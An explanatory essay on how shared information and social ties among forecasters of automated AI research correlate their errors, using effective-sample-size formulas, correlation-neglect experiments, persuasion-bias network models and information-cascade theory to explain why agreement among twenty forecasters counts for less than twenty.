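# How social clustering among forecasters shapes predictions about automated AI research

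## What exactly is being forecast, and by whom?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are openly trying to build such systems, and forecasters publish estimates, called timelines, of when they will succeed. The date matters because better AI systems could then produce still better ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loop could compress years of advances into months or less, but also describes frictions that might slow it, such as diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power for experiments.

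Few people write detailed timelines, and many of them know one another. In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that most of the forecasting literature is on blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, not in indexed journals. They thank Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the best-known forecasters in the field, in their acknowledgements. In November of that year, Cotra (2026) discussed new evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and thanked Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for comments and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for help with the modelling. This is not improper, since drafts usually get better when informed people read them.

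If most published timelines for automated AI research come from people who know each other, it is unclear how much their agreement should count. Twenty similar forecasts might be twenty independent readings of good evidence, or they might be two or three people's reading repeated by the others, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. The forecasts are also hard to compare unless the forecasters have the same event in mind, and often they do not.

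### The competing milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. With a colleague, they forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an AC as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers research as well as coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.

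Cotra instead imagines firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company. If the company's technical progress on relevant benchmarks slows by less than 25%, then AI research is fully automated in her sense. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary". *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) places full automation on a longer scale. AI systems reach "adequacy" when they could make any progress at all without people. Farming has never reached adequacy, because its machines still need people to run them. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would help, as it already does for anyone who wants to win as many chess games as possible per dollar. Full automation in Cotra's sense is somewhat beyond parity.

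A company can meet one of these definitions and not another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company progresses at a rate of 100 with its staff and AI systems together and 60 with the AI systems alone, while the best human team in the world would manage 40 without AI. That company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, since 60 is more than 40. It does not have full automation in Cotra's sense, because firing everyone would slow its progress by 40%. The AI Futures Project's test compares AI systems with people who have no AI, whereas Cotra's compares them with people and AI working together, and people may still add a good deal to AI systems that outperform them.

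No company is likely to run any of these experiments. Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it, so the adequacy milestone could pass unnoticed. The same seems to apply, more weakly, to the other milestones, so forecasters may one day disagree about whether an event has already happened.

A measured speed-up avoids that difficulty in principle. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind. To meet it, according to Cotra's summary, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power. The most important measurement so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems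 and employs Cotra, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

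Doubled progress is a long way from doubled labour, and Cotra's arithmetic shows why:

- Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better software. Write *c* and *s* for what each adds to the growth rate. If total growth doubles while *c* stays put, software has to improve 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast. Cotra's figure is perhaps 2.5 to 3, and she widens it to 2 to 3 because nobody knows the exact speed-up or AI's share in it.
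- Software advances themselves need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally (a simple Cobb-Douglas model, in which output rises with the square root of each), then labour alone has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so roughly 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement higher still. Cotra settles on about 10 times.

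She calls this very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the equal weights. It is close to the speed-up of around 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report for themselves. Even so, a company could double its pace in this way and still have good reason to employ all its researchers. For comparison, Kokotajlo's median guess in August was that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up of coding alone.

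Cotra warns that for someone who expects a milestone within a few years, changing its definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". A forecast of two years becomes four or six without any change in the forecaster's view of AI, so the dates two people give may not show whether they agree. Sarma and colleagues think that definitions explain only part of the spread. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which, if right, means that close ties do not force agreement.

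By late 2026, AI systems do much of the work at the leading companies, under human direction. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase may not be due to greater ability alone. At Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March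 to 26% in August. Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they can see

People inside the companies see the most. AI systems go to work there before anyone outside knows they exist, and Chan and colleagues expect that much of the data needed to detect runaway progress will exist only within those walls. Staff also know about plans. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a date it repeated in September in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). (This is another milestone again, since OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision.)

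Yet employees are not good judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, while believing that it made them faster. New data from METR (2026) in February 2026 pointed to a real speed-up with newer models, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still relevant evidence about self-reports. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, it gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the survey and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Staff also work for a company whose value depends on the answer.

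Evaluators such as METR see some of a company's internal evidence without working there. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the Anthropic assessment. According to Lorica, their evidence included performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared a private version of the risk report. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion but only some of its reasons. Even Cotra, a colleague of the assessors, wrote about the assessment without having seen the unredacted text. Anyone who shortens their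 timeline because of the assessment is relying partly on evidence and partly on trust in METR.

The AI Futures Project has no such access. It works from public data and from what people tell its members privately. Kokotajlo's August forecast, for example, drew partly on an unpublished estimate by Greenblatt. The project does, however, publish a quantitative model with every author's settings, so critics can change an assumption and see how the forecast date changes. In November, after METR's assessment, the project's authors shifted their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. A wider community around the project argues about timelines on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong. Sarma and colleagues regard the models this community produces, including one that Cotra published in 2020, as highly influential in research, industry and government, despite the informal venues.

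Academics can bring evidence from other fields. Economists, for instance, have studied how much extra research labour it takes to sustain progress once the easy discoveries are gone, and Chan and colleagues use such work to ask whether progress under automated research would accelerate or fade. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. If *r* is above 1, growth in research labour outruns diminishing returns and progress accelerates; if it is below 1, progress fades. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty. Nobody could derive this argument from watching coding agents at work, inside or outside a company. But academics and AI company staff are not separate groups. The paper's 22 signatories include the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark,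 and the economist Anton Korinek, who lists both a university and Anthropic as his affiliations.

Superforecasters are further removed from the field. They are generalists whom researchers or platforms select for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, so they have a checked record, which almost nobody else here has, though mostly on other subjects and over shorter periods. They also tend to know how often bold predictions about technology come true, but they usually lack first-hand knowledge of AI research. Large expert panels, such as the one whose results the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing in November 2025, offer breadth, since most of their members have probably never read each other's drafts. However, a panellist may spend an hour on a question that Lifland has worked on for years.

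Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions that are independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That seems right, but independence conflicts with access to those organisations. METR, for example, got access to Anthropic on terms that gave Anthropic the right to redact.

### How to read a timeline

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A fuller forecast is a probability distribution over all the possible dates, including very late ones and never. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Quoting only the median hides the chance he gave to a wait of more than four decades. These dates also assume that companies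 go as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that other people tend to omit when they repeat them.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges so narrow that outcomes fall outside them more often than the forecaster said they would.

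A single miss proves little about a forecaster's calibration. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI model would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. This isn't enough to tell whether she was overconfident, because a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss four times in ten. Separating bad luck from bad calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. For automated AI research itself, each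 milestone is a single event that has not happened yet.

A published forecast may also contain other people's opinions. Forecasters distinguish an independent impression, based on the evidence alone, from an all-things-considered forecast, which also gives weight to what others believe. The AI Futures Project labels its headline forecasts as all-things-considered, and for one number it shows the difference. Its simplest model takes the speed-up that AI gives to coding, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the speed-up for an Automated Coder at 20, so the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. He inferred a doubling time of about 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's employees, but used 5 months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that the pace was slower.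 This change moves the Automated Coder from about 15 months away to about 21.

So deference alone moved that estimate by half a year. Deferring was sensible for Kokotajlo, since Lifland and Greenblatt know the subject and might have noticed something he had missed. But a reader who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's now counts Lifland's judgement twice, once directly and once through Kokotajlo's number, and couldn't tell this from the dates alone.

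## Why do twenty forecasters who share information count for fewer than twenty?

Averaging forecasts works because errors cancel. If one forecaster's date is two years too early and another's is two years too late, their average is exactly right. If both are two years too early, so is the average, and adding eighteen more people who make the same mistake will not improve it. How much averaging helps therefore depends on how correlated the forecasters' errors are.

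### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose *n* people forecast the same date. Each person's error (the forecast minus the true date) is zero on average and has variance *s*², so *s* is the size of a typical error. Every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two errors are identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. Here there are *n* variances of *s*² and, counting each pair in both orders, *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*²:

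variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = (*s*²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent errors, *r* is 0 and the variance is just *s*²/*n*. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent people whose average would be as precise as the group's, so it is the *m* for which *s*²/*m* equals the expression above:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Survey statisticians already had the same correction for people sampled from the same household or village. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

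If the errors of twenty forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of forecasters is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. If each has a typical error of four years, someone who assumes independence will compute a standard error of 4/√20, or about 0.9 years, for the average. The true standard error is about 2.9 years, larger by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that person's 95% range has only about a 45% chance of containing the true date.

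Adding more forecasters barely helps, because the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r* as *n* grows. We can think of each forecaster's error as a shared part, with variance *rs*², plus a private part. Averaging shrinks the private parts towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

| Number of forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
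| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.3. Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds on the value of correlated forecasters "remarkably low". A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), called their result surprising in its subtitle.

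The choice of the next forecaster therefore matters a good deal. Adding a twenty-first member of the same group raises the effective number of forecasters from 1.90 to 1.91. Adding an equally accurate outsider with independent errors could raise it to 2.9, but only if the outsider's forecast gets enough weight. In a plain average of all twenty-one forecasts, it rises to just 2.1.

Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of automated AI research, but it can be high in other fields. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) cite correlations between experts of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. If errors correlate at 0.82, then however many experts there are, they count for no more than about 1.2 independent ones.

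The formula treats all forecasters as equally accurate and all pairs as equally close, and it leaves out any bias that the whole group has. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, writes the expected squared error of an average as the squared bias, plus 1/*n* of the average variance, plus (*n* − 1)/*n* of the average covariance. With no bias, this is the formula above. Adding members to a group that habitually forecasts three years too early does not correct that bias.

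### What a group loses when its members converge

Page is better known for an identity about a single question after the answer is in, which he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

"Variance" here means the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. Page calls it diversity. Suppose three people forecast that a milestone is 2, 4 and 9 years away, and it arrives after 6. Their errors are 4, 2 and 3 years, so the average squared error is (16 + 4 + 9)/3, or 9.67. The forecasts average 5 and their variance is 8.67. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 1, which matches the squared error of the average forecast, since it misses by one year.

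Now suppose that the third forecaster talks to the other two before publishing and changes 9 years to 3. This person was three years too late and is now three years too early, so nobody has become more or less accurate. But the forecasts are now 2, 4 and 3, and their variance has dropped to 0.67. Their average is now off by three years instead of one, which raises its squared error from 1 to 9. The average would have stayed as accurate only if the individuals' average squared error had fallen by as much as the variance did.

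Convergence does not always do this damage. If all three had moved to 5, the group's average, their individual forecasts would have become more accurate and the average would not have changed. A reader who saw three people say "5 years" might still conclude that the date was nearly certain.

Romaniega (2023), in a critique of well-known theorems about diverse groups, points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity, and that more diversity does not by itself reduce the error. If a fourth person joins the original three and forecasts 25 years, the variance rises from 8.67 to 81.5, and the average misses by four years instead of one. A post on LessWrong, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to using the identity as an argument for intellectual modesty. This seems right, because the identity compares the average with a typical member of the group. A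 forecaster with good reason to think she knows more than the others cannot use it to decide whether to defer.

### Where correlated errors come from

Many forecasters read the same things. Broomell and Budescu quote the decision theorist Peter Morris as saying that most experts base their opinions "on roughly the same body of data". For example, anyone who forecasts automated AI research has probably taken METR's assessment of Anthropic into account. If its estimate of the speed-up is too high, they will all tend to forecast dates that are too early, even those who have never spoken to one another. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how to combine opinions that depend on each other because they draw on the same data.

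Forecasters who use different evidence can still have correlated opinions if the evidence itself is correlated. Broomell and Budescu modeled each expert as taking a weighted average of several cues and adding random noise. They found that the correlation between the cues was central to the correlation between experts. If one expert looks only at the first cue, another looks only at the second, and the cues have a correlation of 0.5, then the experts' opinions also have a correlation of 0.5 before noise is added. Benchmark scores and AI companies' revenues may be related in this way, so a forecaster who uses one may be less independent of a forecaster who uses the other than it seems. The model also implies that noisier experts correlate less, so low correlation may be a sign of carelessness.

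Copying can make forecasts correlated even when people start with separate evidence. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) extends Clemen and Winkler's model to experts who see some of the others' forecasts before they report their own. Suppose Ann's and Ben's own views have independent errors, each with variance *s*². Ann reports her own view, while Ben reports the average of his view and hers. A reader who averages the two reports gives Ann's view a weight of three quarters and Ben's a quarter, and the result has variance 0.625*s*². Ben's report alone has variance 0.5*s*². The reader would have done better to ignore Ann's report, because Ben's already gives her view the right weight. Partial deference, like Kokotajlo's to Lifland and Greenblatt, is much milder than an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence altogether.

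People can also make the same mistake because they reason in the same way. If two forecasters assume that a trend will continue at a steady rate, and the rate changes, both will be wrong in the same direction, even if they fitted the trend to different data. Language models are a clear example. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that different models' errors on forecasting questions have a correlation of 0.77. It puts the effective size of a group of three models at about 1.3, while the formula above gives 1.2. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites 2025 research in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Human forecasters who consult the same few models may pick up some of this correlation even if they never read each other's work.

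The cause of the correlation matters because shared evidence can make a group's average forecast more accurate even when it makes the forecasters less independent. Suppose that twenty forecasters each have a typical error of four years, with a correlation of 0.1. Then they all read a good new report. Their typical error falls to two years, but the correlation rises to 0.5 because they now share any errors in the report. The effective number of forecasters drops from 6.9 to 1.9, yet the standard error of their average improves slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 years.

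Copying can be sensible for Ben, because his report is better than his private view was, but it adds nothing to what he and the forecaster he copied already knew between them. At best, a reader can recover the average of their original views.

### Why agreement cannot settle the matter

Correlated errors reduce the value of a group of forecasters. Agreement is a poor guide to this correlation because it can come from good evidence as well as from copying or shared mistakes. Under the formula's assumptions, the expected variance among the forecasts is *s*²(1 − *r*), which is small if the forecasters are accurate or if they are wrong in the same way.

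If twenty forecasts have a standard deviation of one year, you can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters' errors are independent or correlated. If the errors are independent, each forecaster's typical error would be one year, and the standard error of the average would be about 0.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error would be 3.2 years, and the standard error of the average would be 3 years.

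Economists can estimate how forecasters' errors correlate by comparing many years of forecasts with what happened. No one can yet do this for automated AI research. Researchers can instead look at forecasters' errors on related questions that have already resolved, or at how the forecasters formed their views, but either method requires more than a list of predicted dates.

Correlating forecasts across many questions doesn't help much either. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many pages the magazine had sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60, but some of that must reflect real changes in sales that the staff could partly detect. Two people who always gave the exact right answer would have a correlation of 1 and no errors.

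How much confidence to draw from forecasters' agreement can depend on whether they used the same evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds on an event and each ends up at 70%. If they read the same report, their combined probability should stay at 70%. If they instead found separate pieces of evidence that are independent given whether the event happens, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, which would be overconfident if both people had read the same report.

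### Counting the same information twice

People do treat overlapping estimates as independent, even when they can see the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Their subjects, mostly students in Bonn, estimated an unknown number and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each generated a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of a different computer. Subjects knew how the figures were produced, had a diagram of the process and answered test questions about it before they began.

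In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Subjects in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could have worked backwards: if 10.5 is the average of 12 and something, the something is 9. Anyone who simply averaged the four visible numbers got 9.88, because A's estimate of 12 was in all of them. (The true number was 10, so the mistake happened to pay in that round. Across many rounds it makes estimates swing too far towards A.)

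Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for a subject who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for one who ignored it. With 47 people in each group, the median was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. With triple the stakes, the median was still 0.65, and subjects did not improve over ten rounds. The median was also high, at 0.69, when groups of eight traded assets whose value depended on the unknown number. Subjects were split, though. In a statistical model with two types of people, about 17% of subjects were close to the correct answer and about 83% were close to ignoring the overlap completely.

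Subjects apparently found it hard to notice the problem, but they could correct a distortion once they recognised it. When the experimenters told them to think carefully about what the intermediaries do, the median fell to 0.09. Subjects also had no trouble when the intermediaries simply multiplied a computer's estimate by 1.5.

A second experiment, in Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, is closer to reading timelines. In it, 284 people estimated Germany's economic growth in 2012 from newspaper articles. One article reported a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Some subjects also read about an older forecast of 1.3% by one of those institutes, which was already part of the joint forecast. The second article should not have changed their estimates, but it raised the median from 0.82% to 1.1%. Reminding subjects that the institute had taken part in the joint forecast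 did not help, so the hint that worked in the laboratory may not work in other settings.

These experiments recorded people's estimates but did not ask how sure they were, so the link to overconfidence comes from the accompanying theory. Someone who reads Ann's and Ben's reports as two independent views believes that the variance of their average is 0.5*s*², when it is 0.625*s*². That error is modest with only two reports, but with twenty reports and a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence understates the standard error by a factor of 3.2, as before. If the reader also judges the forecasters' accuracy from how closely they agree, the factor rises to about 4.6, because shared errors don't show up in the spread.

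### How repetition spreads through a network

Forecasters also read one another repeatedly, over years. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models this kind of repeated exchange. "Persuasion bias" is the paper's term for failing to allow for repetition in what one hears. In the model, everyone starts with some private evidence. In each round, people average their own opinion with the current opinions of those they listen to, as if everything they heard were new. But after the first round, some of what they hear is their own earlier opinion, coming back through others.

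*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) gives an example with four equally well-informed people. Person 1 listens only to person 4, person 2 listens to 1 and 3, person 3 listens to everyone, and person 4 listens to 1 and 3. If they each keep averaging their own opinion with those they hear, all four end up with the same opinion. In that shared opinion, the original evidence of persons 1 to 4 has weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, respectively. Person 1 has the most influence because everyone else listens to person 1. Persons 3 and 4 each have two listeners, but person 4 has almost twice as much influence as person 3 because one of person 4's listeners is person 1.

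The group's final opinion would have been most accurate if each person's initial view had counted for 25%. With the actual weights, it is as precise as the average of about 3.2 independent people's opinions, so the group loses fairly little accuracy. Anyone judging the group from outside could be misled much more, since four people who began with different views now agree completely. If the four instead sit in a ring and each listens to both neighbours, the weights are equal and the consensus is as accurate as it can be, despite the bias.

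DeMarzo and colleagues also predicted that people's opinions on many separate issues would line up along a single spectrum. If this applies to AI forecasters, their answers to different questions, such as when coding will be automated and how fast progress will be afterwards, do not independently confirm one another.

Laboratory tests mostly support the model. Brandts and colleagues had groups of four exchange estimates for sixteen rounds over networks like the two above, and paid them for accuracy. With practice, the weights in the uneven network came close to the model's predictions, and the weights in the ring moved towards equality. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) had found that people who listen to many others also gain influence, which the original model does not predict. Brandts and colleagues repeated the test on that study's uneven network, and their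 results again fitted the original model. Throughout the experiment, their subjects could see a diagram of who listened to whom, which readers of AI timelines do not have.

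## How does an information cascade start, and what stops it?

In the networks of DeMarzo and colleagues, people keep using their own evidence, although other people's opinions dilute it. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence, and it is rational for each of them to do so. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently worked out how this can happen.

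Banerjee imagines a hundred diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all think at first that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each has also had a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and ninety-nine of them favour B. But the diner with the only tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The next diner sees this and works out what the first diner's tip must have been. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the diner behind her learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred end up at A, though their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

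If she had gone to B anyway, everyone behind her would have gone there too. Following the crowd did her no harm that she could have foreseen, but it deprived the other diners of her information. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality".

### Two matching answers are enough

Bikhchandani and colleagues' model applies to any yes-or-no question, such as whether a milestone will arrive before 2030. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability *p*, say 0.7. People answer in public, one after another. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and they care only about being right.

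Alice goes first and has only her own evidence, so her answer reveals it. Suppose she says yes. If Bob's evidence also points to yes, he agrees. If it points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Bob says no, Carol is in the same position Alice was in and follows her own evidence. If Bob says yes, Carol knows that Alice's evidence pointed to yes and that Bob's probably did, which makes the odds on yes about 3 to 1. Even if her own evidence points to no, it only multiplies those odds by 3/7, leaving a 57% chance of yes, so she says yes either way. Dan therefore learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

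To see how often this goes wrong, suppose that the true answer is yes:

- Alice and Bob both say yes with probability 0.595. Either both have correct evidence (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or only Alice does and Bob's coin comes up yes (0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.105). A correct cascade begins.
- They both say no with probability 0.195 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, plus another 0.105 for the coin). A wrong cascade begins.
- They disagree with probability 0.21, and Carol and Dan start afresh.

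Each new pair faces the same chances, so right and wrong cascades occur in the ratio 0.595 to 0.195, which means about 75% end up right and 25% wrong. Adding more people to the line doesn't help, because the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is only 0.04%, and nobody adds information once one has. A lone forecaster would be wrong 30% of the time, so hearing others' answers removes only a sixth of the errors. If twenty people answered without hearing one another, their majority would be wrong about 3% of the time.

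Breaking ties with a coin flip causes some of the wrong cascades. If people with balanced evidence always followed their own private evidence instead, a wrong cascade would form about 16% of the time.

A cascade can lead people to share a mistake, but it produces false certainty only in those who miscount the evidence. People who understand the model know that twenty yeses in a row reflect only Alice's evidence and perhaps Bob's, so they put the chance of yes at about 75% before looking at their own evidence. An outsider who treated the twenty answers as independent would put the odds of yes at more than 20 million to one.

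Cascades start even sooner when the best-informed person speaks first. Suppose that Alice's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob no longer faces a tie when his evidence conflicts with hers. Hers is slightly better, so he follows her whatever he has found. Everyone else does the same, and the whole group is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if Alice's evidence had been no better than the others'. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that people might do better to speak in reverse order of accuracy, though they doubt that this would happen by itself. In the model, at least, a respected forecaster who publishes early can leave the group less well informed than it would have been without that respect.

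### Why cascades are fragile

People who join a cascade add no evidence to it, so a small amount of public evidence can end it, however many have joined. Suppose that after Alice and Bob have both said yes, someone publishes a study that points to no and is as reliable as one person's private evidence. The odds on yes drop from about 3:1 to 1.3:1. Carol's own evidence now decides what she says, so Dan can learn from her answer.

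Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such publications help. With *p* at 0.75, a line of a thousand people ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public piece of evidence along the way raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But weak evidence that comes out before anyone has spoken can make some people worse off, because early speakers may rely on it and reveal less of what they know themselves.

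In one of the paper's real-life examples, the share of growers in a New Mexico village planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The corn yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This is weak evidence for cascades, since people who have eaten the corn don't need to infer anything from their neighbours.

A latecomer whose evidence is better than the others' can also break a cascade, because she has more reason to trust her own evidence. A group can keep a cascade from forming too early by preventing the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in line may all agree to this. The first few then have to use their own evidence, which benefits everyone after them.

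### Cascades in the laboratory

Economists test the model with two urns that hold different mixtures of coloured balls. The experimenter secretly picks an urn, each subject privately sees one ball from it, and the subjects take turns publicly guessing which urn it is. The best-known early test, by Anderson and Holt (1997), used six people per sequence, and a ball indicated the right urn two times in three. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, suspected that six people were too few to show how long a cascade lasts. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reports unbroken cascades in 64% of Anderson and Holt's sequences and broken ones in another 27%. Subjects whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, whereas the model predicts that they never would.

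Goeree and colleagues had students guess in sequences of 20 or 40, paying them a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one. In the working paper, only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of 116 sequences of 40 ended in one unbroken cascade, though in theory nearly all of them should have. Cascades kept forming and collapsing, on average between three and eight times per sequence.

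Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had seen a ball that contradicted it. Their choices therefore carried information, and the next people in line mostly went back to relying on their own information. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in just over 21% of cases, whereas a right cascade gave way to a wrong one in under 6%. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them little, and everyone knows this. In the model, every answer is at least slightly informative, so a long enough line of people learns the truth. This can take a while, though, because most wrong cascades that broke re-formed on the same wrong answer.

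Subjects also follow others less than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that when subjects would have done better to go against their own evidence, they still followed it most of the time. The average subject went against her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

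Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should*, thought that Weizsäcker's result overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of people's evidence from the data, but the subjects knew the true figure. Using that figure and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, they found that subjects followed others against their own evidence in 60% of the cases where this was the better choice, rather than the earlier estimate of 44%. Subjects did so once the odds in favour of following reached about 1.6 to 1, and they earned 87% of what they could have. The bias towards one's own evidence remains after the correction, but it is fairly mild.

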